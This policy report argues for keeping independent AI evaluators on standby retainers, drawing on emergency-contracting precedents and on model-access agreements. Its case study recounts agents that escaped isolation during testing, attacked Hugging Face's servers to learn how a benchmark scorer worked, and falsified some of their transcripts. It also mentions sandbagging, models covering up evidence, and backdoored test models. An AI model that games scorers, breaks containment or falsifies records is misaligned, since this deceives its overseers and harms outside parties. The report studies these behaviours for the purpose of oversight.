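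The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) said that the Trump administration chose Emergent despite a history of serious deficiencies and warnings that it was not ready. Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report* described emails in which Sean Kirk, then a senior manufacturing executive, acknowledged telling his superiors that quality control was inadequate. He had told them before Emergent signed a separate $482 million contract to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Democrats led both committees, so their account of the administration's motives deserves some caution, but that caution does not apply to the number of ruined doses.

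Emergent is the best evidence that paying a standby fee does not guarantee readiness. The government could have made more of the money conditional on successful trial batches, and an AI agency could similarly withhold part of the annual fee until the evaluators pass an unannounced drill. The agency should also keep a second team under contract. The fee for a few evaluators is tiny compared with $628 million, but an agency with only one supplier has no alternative if that supplier's work is poor.

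### Europe's cybersecurity reserve

Of the precedents, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve uses the skills closest to those needed for AI evaluation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve and contracts private security companies in advance to help victims of major cyberattacks. Its legal basis, the Cyber Solidarity Act, came into force in February 2025. That August, the European Commission announced an agreement with ENISA and a contribution of €36 million (*ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025).

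According to eeNews Europe, a hospital or power company under attack must request the Reserve's help through its national incident response team or cyber crisis authority, which sends the request to ENISA, while a central team called CERT-EU handles requests for EU institutions. ENISA assesses each request before the responders begin. These steps should keep small incidents from using up the Reserve, but they add two decisions to each activation. A government that required similar approvals before calling in AI evaluators could easily lose the day or two that the retainer was meant to save.

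ENISA has offered up to €18 million over four years for three providers to work in nine member states. If the nine states shared the maximum equally, each would get €500,000 of help a year. That might pay for a few serious incidents, but probably not for a long recovery in several countries at once. According to Patterno's tender listing, *IT Cybersecurity Services for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, ENISA was still advertising for providers in 2026.

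ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* says that providers must pass a check on who owns or controls them. It also says that countries can convert services they have not used for an incident into preparedness work, if the contract allows it. This is the scheme's most useful idea, because the public gets something for its money even in a year with few incidents.

AI evaluators could do the same by spending their unused days on new tests and drills, but the contract would need to stop this work from using up the days meant for emergencies. If a team uses all 60 of its prepaid days by October, it has none left for a government that calls in November. It would be safer to let the team do preparatory work throughout the year, require it to drop that work when called, and fund the emergency work separately.

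ENISA's page on the Reserve mentions no activation, so no published results show how quickly the responders arrive or how much they help.

### Oil spills, where the shipowner pays

The US government requires shipowners to arrange their own standby response to oil spills at sea. Congress imposed this duty in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and the final rule on ships' response plans appeared in the Federal Register (1996). According to a U.S. Coast Guard circular that quotes the statute's main requirements, owners must secure, by contract or another approved means, enough private personnel and equipment to clean up a worst-case spill as far as practicable. The plan must also name a person with full authority to start the clean-up, who must immediately contact the responders and the federal official in charge.

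Ships that pose a greater danger have stricter duties. Under U.S. federal regulations (eCFR), a ship other than a tanker that carries oil as cargo must secure responders for the kind of small spill it is most likely to have. One that carries oil only as fuel must plan for such a spill and identify responders, but it doesn't need a contract with them.

One form of agreement that the Coast Guard accepts must let it verify the responder's availability through tests, inspections and exercises, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. Owners must also list the location and quantity of each piece of equipment, unless the Coast Guard has already evaluated the responder. In this form of agreement, the responder acknowledges only that it "intends to commit" its resources.

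The U.S. Coast Guard tried a more relaxed approach to salvage and firefighting, setting only general requirements. When it reconsidered them, it explained that it had expected owners to choose suitable contractors and the benefits of a fast response to be enough incentive for an industry to develop. Governments that hope AI developers will arrange adequate outside testing for similar reasons will probably need specific rules too.

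A similar rule for AI would require a developer to hold a contract with an approved evaluator before it trained or released a model above some threshold. The developer would also have to name an employee with full authority to let the evaluators in. The government would not have to pay the standby fee, and the developer could not claim that it had nobody to call. But the evaluator's income would depend on the company it was judging. This dependence matters less with oil, because anyone can see a slick and the responder has no obvious reason to call it harmless. The shipping rules also establish only what owners must arrange, so they are not evidence that responders perform well in a large spill.

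### Where standby contracts fail

The five cases differ most in whether anybody had really set capacity aside.

| | Was the capacity reserved? | Was it tested beforehand? | Did several customers call at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA's advance contracts | Not for tarps, which suppliers did not have to store for FEMA | GAO found weak guidance and training | Yes, in the 2017 hurricanes and in COVID-19 |
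| CDC's laboratories | Partly, through payments for equipment and supplies | CDC ordered an H5 test early, but announced no drill results | No surge on record, but likely in a large outbreak |
| Emergent | Yes | Known quality problems did not stop the award | This was not what went wrong |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Yes, as pre-committed services | No published results | No activation on record, but one tender has nine countries sharing three providers |
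| Oil-spill responders | Responders state an intention to commit resources | The Coast Guard may inspect and hold exercises | Possible, but most spills are separate accidents |

A supplier can safely promise the same team to several customers if their emergencies are unrelated. Suppose ten customers share one team, and each has a 1 per cent chance of needing it in any week. If the emergencies are independent, when one customer calls there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least one other will call in the same week (1 − 0.99⁹). If one event causes all ten emergencies, the chance is 100 per cent. Oil spills are mostly independent. Hurricanes and pandemics often affect many customers at once, and so does a capability jump, because a widely available model reaches every government at the same time.

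That makes zero-hour arrangements riskier for AI than they appear. An evaluator could sign one with the United States, Britain and the EU in good faith, and then all three could call on the same morning. The contract should therefore require the evaluator to disclose its other standby commitments and say whose call takes priority. FEMA's experience suggests that a government that leaves this unsettled will find out whether it has priority only during the emergency.

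Debris contractors have started work quickly under advance contracts, and in 2017 such contracts accounted for more than half of FEMA's and the Army Corps' contract spending. But none of the audits compares similar disasters with and without advance contracts, so they cannot show how many days the contracts saved.

### How AI evaluation differs

The older contracts all cover things that officials can count. FEMA can order 150,000 tarps and CDC can ask for 10,000 tests a week, but an order for "ten evaluations" could mean almost anything. LawAI stresses how uncertain the form of future AI crises is, and recommends flexible capacity over preparation for a fixed set of scenarios. But the less a contract specifies, the harder it is to enforce. The best compromise is probably to fix the staffing and deadlines but leave the choice of tests open.

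Poor work is also harder to spot in AI evaluation than in vaccine manufacturing. Inspectors could reject Emergent's vaccine because they knew what a good dose should contain. But a report that a model cannot design a dangerous virus looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators failed to draw it out. Drills should therefore include some models whose abilities the agency already knows. For instance, the agency could have another team train a small model to perform a forbidden task only after an unusual prompt, then see whether the evaluators find the hidden ability. A team that passed might still miss abilities in a frontier model, but one that repeatedly missed planted abilities should not be on retainer.

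AI evaluation is easier than supplying tarps or meals in one respect, because any number of governments can use the same finding. If the United States, Britain and the EU all called on one evaluator about the same model, the evaluator could test it once and report to all three. All three would have to agree beforehand on what to test and how to share secrets, which would be difficult if the tests used classified knowledge. But such an agreement could reduce the competition for scarce teams.

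The biggest difference is that the AI developer controls the model that needs testing. A hurricane has no owner who could stop crews from clearing the roads, and CDC's laboratories can test samples from patients all over the country. Companies that call in the EU's cyber responders want help, so they have good reason to open their networks. An AI developer may not want outsiders to test a startling new model, especially if their findings could delay a release worth billions. Of the five precedents, only the oil-spill rules put the duty to prepare on the company that controls the hazard, and they do so by law rather than through a government contract.

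## How evaluators on retainer would get access to the model

A retainer does not oblige the developer to give evaluators access to its model. If the model is on sale, evaluators can open an account and test it as customers do, but the safeguards will be on and the developer can close the account. They can't buy an unreleased version, a copy with weaker safeguards or the records of what the model has done inside the company. To get those within days, they need a standing access agreement that is in force before the crisis and sets out which models, tools and records they may use. The government could make this agreement with the developer and bring in its evaluators under it, or the evaluators could make their own.

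### Access through the government

In August 2024, CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The testing can include models with reduced safeguards and can take place in classified settings. Both provisions would matter after a jump in capabilities. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse to write code that attacks a bank, which leaves testers unsure whether it could. Some tests of weapons knowledge are classified, so testers can't run them on a developer's ordinary servers.

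The developers agreed to show their models to CAISI, a government body, but public descriptions of the agreements don't settle whether CAISI may bring in contractors. CAISI clearly wants outside help with frontier models, since it has SecureBio and four other suppliers ready for chemical and biological assessments. But those suppliers could do much of that work on models already on sale. A developer might also reasonably object to a contractor that works for its rivals.

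If the evaluators cannot get access to the model, they could write the tests and CAISI's staff, who do have access, could run them. This works for a benchmark that a program can score, but it works badly for elicitation, because each new attempt depends on what the model did in the last one. If the evaluators cannot see the outputs, a CAISI employee has to describe each failure to them, and CAISI then needs nearly as many skilled people as it would without a retainer.

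Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, adds a period for government testing before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross its threshold and become "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before the developers first release them to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

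Evaluators on retainer could do a lot in 30 days if the government orders the work quickly. A team that starts on day two would have four weeks. An AI Talent order takes 58 days according to the Pentagon's guide, so it would arrive almost a month after the period ended. The order that sets the 30-day period also has gaps that no contract with an evaluator can fill. It is voluntary for developers, and its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a jump in biological capabilities would not trigger it. Evaluators without clearances could test a covered model but could not learn whether their results put it over the threshold.

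The order does not seem to guarantee contractors a role. The Federation of American Scientists describes both the benchmarking and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint FFRDCs as assessors, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. In the meantime, an agency could probably hire cleared contractors to help with its own tests. Whether the developer could refuse them access to the model should be settled in writing before a crisis.

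Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

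Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began, so it has almost no track record. It also looks slow, because the AI Office must first consult a board of member states, the request must give its legal basis, reasons and a deadline, and the Act sets no emergency timetable. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer has only used internally. The experts must also be independent of every provider of AI models, which could disqualify evaluators with funding ties to developers.

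Still, Article 92 requires the developer to give evaluators access to its model, and it allows those evaluators to be outsiders. The American arrangements leave both points open. The Commission could use a framework contract to choose and vet its experts now, then appoint them under Article 92 when it needs them.

### Access through the evaluator's own agreements

Evaluators have tested unreleased models for years, under terms that mostly favoured the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which let evaluators publish research only after OpenAI had approved it in writing. The contracts also made the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluators' own work product confidential.

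Those clauses would hinder a government that relied on the same evaluators. Suppose a team finds that an unreleased model can break into company networks. Under terms like these, the team may disclose confidential information if a law or court order requires it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A call under a retainer is neither a law nor a court order, so the team would need OpenAI's permission to tell the government what it had found. The contract terms were also confidential, so a government negotiating a retainer might not be able to find out that its evaluator was bound by them.

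Developers began to offer evaluators more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. One evaluator can therefore have access to models from four competing developers at once, which a government would want in a team it might call on in a crisis involving any of them.

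In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A developer could keep that pledge whether it gave evaluators a great deal of access or very little. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

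Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had started work as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a short news summary for the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, quotes several terms from Anthropic's announcement. METR's staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks.

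OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of each group's job. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting.

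The terms of three of these agreements are public in enough detail to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and some of the staff responsible | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
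| What the developer can keep out of a public report | Information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and every result on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access it asked for, and whether OpenAI agreed |

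All three are improvements on the older contracts, because the evaluators can tell readers what they were not allowed to see or print. METR was still working under terms that gave Anthropic a veto when it published a review of the company's August risk report on 20 October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. But the review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and presumably contained less that the company would want to hide.

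Deeper access has so far led to heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories Anthropic announced in October. An official who read only the published version would have to take METR's word for much of it. The redactions may well be reasonable in a public document, but they give governments a strong reason to secure their own right to the full version.

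OpenAI's terms would cause the most difficulty with unreleased models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish anything about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms Transluce lists do not mention a government. If Transluce found a dangerous new ability in that model, everyone entitled to the full findings would be connected to OpenAI.

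According to Apollo Research's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having casual remarks reported as fact. But in the first two days of a crisis, an engineer's informal account of what went wrong may be the best evidence available, and waiting for OpenAI to formally attest to it could take most of that time.

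Developers also expect time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a delay, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is ordinary practice for software vulnerabilities, and it needn't conflict with a retainer if the delay applies only to public release.

Access also depends on how easily a developer can reduce or withdraw it. Transluce can ask for more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to its board committee. Apollo Research has already had such a dispute. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes, although the announced plan had covered training, testing and internal use. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety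 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

Safety problems can also interrupt access. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes how Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity testing after incidents involving Claude, then resumed it with new security requirements for evaluators. The pause may have been sensible, but when a model has just done something alarming, a government would want it tested, and the developer is likely to lock it down for the same reason.

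An evaluator's own access is therefore valuable to a government mainly because the team already has laptops, working accounts and some idea of whom to ask. METR's six people at Anthropic could presumably start on a new question the same day, if their agreement allowed it. They don't have permission to work for the government while they are there, or to report to it.

### What evaluators need in a crisis

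What evaluators need depends on what officials want to know. After a capability jump, officials ask what the model can do, and evaluators need the model and time to experiment with it. After an incident, officials ask why the model did something and whether it will do it again, so evaluators also need records. METR's July 2026 post *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* covers the second kind of inquiry, including the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. A government will often face both kinds of question at once, since an incident may be the first sign of a capability jump.

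Taken together, the arrangements of 2025 and 2026 suggest a minimum list:

- The exact version that caused the alarm, including an unreleased one, with a way to confirm that nobody has changed it. UK AISI's failure to verify OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5 shows how a government can have a working relationship with a developer and still not be able to test the launch version properly.
- A copy with reduced safeguards. OpenAI let evaluators test for cyber and biological risks both with and without safeguards, so this is an established practice.
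- Raw chains of thought, which have helped evaluators to spot sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.
- The developer's own test results and records of what the model has done in internal use.
- Employees who can explain those records and who have permission to speak.
- Enough computing capacity to run many attempts at the same time.
- A promise that the developer will not keep or read the evaluators' tests. OpenAI has offered "zero-data retention" where evaluators needed it.

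Computing capacity is easy to leave out of an agreement because people rarely think of it as access. Suppose a task takes the model eight hours and the evaluators want sixty attempts, about the number needed to reveal an ability that appears once in twenty tries. The attempts would take twenty days if run one after another, but only eight hours if run all at once. If the developer gives evaluators an ordinary customer's account, the limit on use would make their access nearly useless in a crisis.

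A less obvious worry is that the model may have tampered with the records evaluators need. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools like any other critical security system. Before relying on the logs of the model under investigation, evaluators need to know whether it could write to them. The simplest precaution is for the developer to copy all relevant records, as soon as the government activates the retainer, to a place the model cannot access.

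Evaluators usually want earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, because they help to explain where a behaviour came from. They would have been useful in the Hugging Face incident, which Apollo Research traces to a much earlier stage of development. But an official who has to decide by Friday whether to warn the banks mostly needs to know what the current version can do, so the checkpoints can wait until the second week, as long as the developer doesn't delete them.

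### Why access may not produce an answer

Brookings' warning that access is not evidence applies even to METR's October assessment. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

A large company produces far more material than a small team can read. Six people with access to thousands of internal documents and millions of transcripts will spend their first days working out what is there. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks testing a single system at OpenAI, the one that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A government that wants results in three days has to ask for something narrower than a test like this.

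If evaluators search for problems without a definite target and find none, nobody knows whether to feel reassured. Apollo Research proposes building embedded evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or falsify. Its pilot at OpenAI does this. One claim being tested is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear counterexample would refute.

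That design suits a crisis. When the government activates a retainer, the developer could have twelve hours to state in writing what it believes the model can and cannot do, and on what evidence. Evaluators can immediately start trying to disprove a claim such as "It cannot take over a defended network without human help." If they succeed, officials have a clear answer within days. Otherwise, officials at least know how many attempts the team made, with which tools and for how long. The developer may choose claims that are true but irrelevant, so the official who activates the retainer should be able to add others.

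What evaluators can learn from access also depends on their expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that evaluators' skills and the ability to repeat their tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would be useful even within a single crisis, since a second team could rerun a test that gave a surprising result before officials acted on it.

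### The clauses of a three-way agreement

Evaluators could get access through CAISI's agreements with developers, though these may not extend to contractors. Evaluators embedded at a developer already have access, but they may not be free to report to a government. If CAISI, the developer and the evaluators all signed one agreement, it could solve both problems.

It would be easier to write one common text than a separate agreement for every combination. With five developers and four evaluators, a government would need twenty three-way contracts. If each of them signs the same text, it needs nine signatures besides its own. CAISI could attach the text to its existing agreements with the five developers and to each evaluator's retainer. The main clauses would be these:

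1. *Activation.* The event that activates the retainer also starts the developer's duties, so officials do not have to ask twice. The evaluators should be able to request activation themselves, because they may be the first outsiders to see the jump.
2. *People.* The developer vets named evaluators in advance and raises any objections then. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, which is reasonable for a planned project but could cost days in an emergency.
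3. *Access.* The developer provides the minimum list within 24 hours. It keeps accounts and devices ready and lets the evaluators log in during drills.
4. *Reporting.* The government receives the complete findings as soon as they exist. The developer gets them at the same moment and can add corrections, but cannot hold them back. Statements by employees go in too, marked as unconfirmed until the developer attests to them.
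5. *Publication.* A public version can come later, after the developer has had time to fix the problem. It can remove information only in categories listed beforehand, and the evaluators can say what is missing and how much it mattered.
6. *Earlier promises.* The developer agrees that no other confidentiality contract with the evaluator prevents a report under this one. Without this clause, an old non-disclosure agreement could undo all the others.
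7. *Security.* Evaluators meet an agreed standard for protecting the model and its records. The agreement also settles who is liable if something leaks or the model escapes from a test.
8. *Withdrawal.* The developer can suspend access during an activation only for a specific security reason, which it must give in writing to a named official within hours. It has to preserve the model and the records in the meantime.

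Developers have good reason to be cautious about security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit with privileged access to several frontier developers is an attractive target. Working on the developer's own premises and devices, as METR's team does at Anthropic, reduces the risk. The government would have to supply the premises for classified tests.

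A developer would probably also ask the government to use the findings only to judge and reduce the danger, because it might worry that a report written in an emergency would otherwise be used in a lawsuit or reach a competitor. The government can promise to protect trade secrets, but it should say before anyone signs that it can't sensibly promise to ignore evidence of a crime.

The evaluators would also have to follow the government's timetable, accept drills and tell officials about their other agreements. Some might worry that developers will stop confiding in a group that can report to the state. That could happen, particularly at a company whose employees now talk to METR as they would to colleagues. This risk is a reason to limit immediate reporting to activations and the danger signs listed in the agreement, and to leave the evaluator's ordinary work under its usual terms.

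Publishing the conditions of the work would help outsiders judge it. Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. A government could require the same format in every report from a team on retainer, so officials can quickly see whether the team had the right version of the model.

### If the developer refuses

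A three-way agreement can't be used directly against a developer that never signed it, and in the United States signing would be voluntary. If a valuable release were at stake, even a developer that had signed might decide it would lose less by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. A court could take months to rule on the breach.

The government's best leverage over a developer is how it will act if there is no independent finding. When it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a quick independent test might have supported Anthropic's objections, so the company would have had good reason to give testers access. Officials could make it a stated policy that if a developer reports a jump in capability and refuses evaluators access, the government will assume the model can do the worst thing the available evidence makes plausible. The threat works only if the government has the legal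 power to act on that assumption and is willing to use it. The response must also be proportionate, because restricting every model that outsiders have not tested would punish developers for reporting jumps.

Secrecy is harder to deal with than open refusal. If nobody outside the company knows about the jump, no official will activate the retainer. Embedded evaluators might notice it, so the agreement should let them request activation. A developer with neither embedded evaluators nor an agreement with CAISI could keep a dangerous model secret until it was ready to sell it.

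In the EU, the Commission could appoint experts under Article 92 and threaten a fine if the developer refuses access. For a developer with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, enough to matter even when a major release is at stake. But the fine would come long after the decision that the evaluators were supposed to inform, so Article 92 is more useful for persuading developers to cooperate beforehand than for getting evaluators access within days.

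### Foreign and open-weight models

If a foreign company runs the model on its own servers, evaluators may have only a customer's access. The developer could read their prompts, so evaluators should not send classified tests. It could also detect the testing and close the account, or quietly give them a different version of the model. The most useful preparation may be an agreement with another government, since an allied institute such as UK AISI may have access to a developer in its own country. If the developer's home government is a rival, officials will have to rely on the public service and on intelligence.

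Evaluators don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. They can download it, study its inner workings, and repeat a test as often as they like without the developer knowing. The agreement needs to include only the government and the evaluator, plus a contract for computing power of the kind CAISI began looking for in February 2026.

The evaluation itself is more demanding, because a criminal can retrain an open-weight model as well as prompt it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst an attacker might achieve. It asked outside evaluators to review this work over several weeks rather than repeat it, because the experiments needed infrastructure and skills that few organisations outside the major developers have. There may be no such work to review for a foreign model, so the government would have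 to find somebody to do the retraining, perhaps engineers from a domestic developer, with independent evaluators checking the results. Everyone involved should agree on this arrangement before the model appears.

Evaluators may get some warning before an ability reaches open-weight models. In April 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for releasing its models' weights, said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models, Transformer reported. If that gap holds, an ability that first appears in a closed American model could be available to download within half a year. The government should therefore keep the tests its evaluators write for the closed model and run them on each new open-weight release. By then it will be too late to restrict the ability, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but hospitals and banks could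 use the results to decide which defences to repair first.

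## What happened when outside evaluators were called in during 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark found a way to communicate with one another, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), includes a dated account of the work, so it is unusually good evidence of what happens after an evaluator is called in.

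### Six days on site at OpenAI

The last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the break-in on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face reported it. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described a long list of unanswered questions, including those in a 13-point note by Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. On 28 July, METR published its general proposal for investigating such incidents. It agreed terms with OpenAI the next day and started work on the company's premises at 6.30 that evening.

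METR therefore arrived 16 days after the last attack, on the same day it agreed terms. It already knew OpenAI and didn't need a government contract or clearances, so a retainer could hardly have shortened the time between agreement and arrival. A retainer could have saved time in the two weeks before the agreement. If a government had activated one on 21 July and OpenAI had cooperated, the team could have started about a week earlier. OpenAI got some outside help sooner, from advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, perhaps partly because companies often keep such firms on retainer for break-ins.

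OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to do the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company under investigation therefore chose its investigators. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models to analyse the records.

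METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records METR read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's agents compromised more of the company's own systems after 13 July, but that was out of scope. The agreed scope also left out three questions from METR's proposal that an official deciding what to do about the next model would probably have asked first: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

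The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, and the findings changed a great deal each time.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 agent transcripts, then about 200 more, with the full message log arriving late on the last day | A draft on 1 August that drew no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study the messages | A fuller draft on 7 August, which warned that important events could be missing |
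| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, including most of the activity on the agents' message board | A detailed sequence of events, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

METR found the gap in its records by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' log and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. When METR ran the test again on the larger set, it traced 93 of 100 messages to a specific action and probably identified the agents behind another six. Any team on retainer could use this method to get some evidence of its own about whether it has seen everything.

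The falsified transcripts are the best argument against relying on the first draft. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false records of what an agent had done. METR's early search for deception missed them, and the team found them only on the third visit, more than two weeks after it started. The cases it found were obvious, small-scale experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

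Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read selected passages themselves. OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, METR's twelve full searches would have processed about 78 billion tokens. That would take over 32 hours at the original limit and a little over three at the final one.

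GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied. A retainer could require a different model for this work. Sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor would be hard to negotiate, so the practical choice might be an open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers.

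The team also could not run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR could study what the model had written but could not test whether it behaved differently under other circumstances.

### Who controlled the report

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, whereas METR's private report had included more than a hundred. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements during drafting and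 redaction.

Readers of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed about the report's value. One thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that the report should not be called independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite METR next time. A third thought it was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's own account.

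METR's admission partly supports the second reader's objection. But a company that wanted only a favourable report would have had little reason to invite the team back after it complained about missing records. The third reader is right about the value of the final version.

If a government had had the right to see each draft, officials could have read METR's first draft 25 days before the final report became public. METR gave that draft, which warned that the evidence was incomplete, to OpenAI on 1 August, and the final report came out on 26 August. OpenAI's rounds of feedback took up much of that time, including five days between the second draft and the company's response.

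Calling in evaluators earlier might also have preserved more evidence. By the time OpenAI collected the message log on 20 July, agents had enough control of its systems that deleting messages was relatively feasible. Under an access agreement, the company could have copied the log elsewhere as soon as it noticed the attack and kept an isolated copy of the main model for investigators to run.

The records would still have taken time to assemble. On 3 August METR asked for a much broader set, and OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial additional time. Evaluators who arrive a week earlier may therefore spend part of that week waiting. The work also depended on OpenAI's invitation, so the case shows how quickly a team can start when a developer wants it there, but it doesn't show whether a government could have sent one.

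### A longer inquiry at Anthropic

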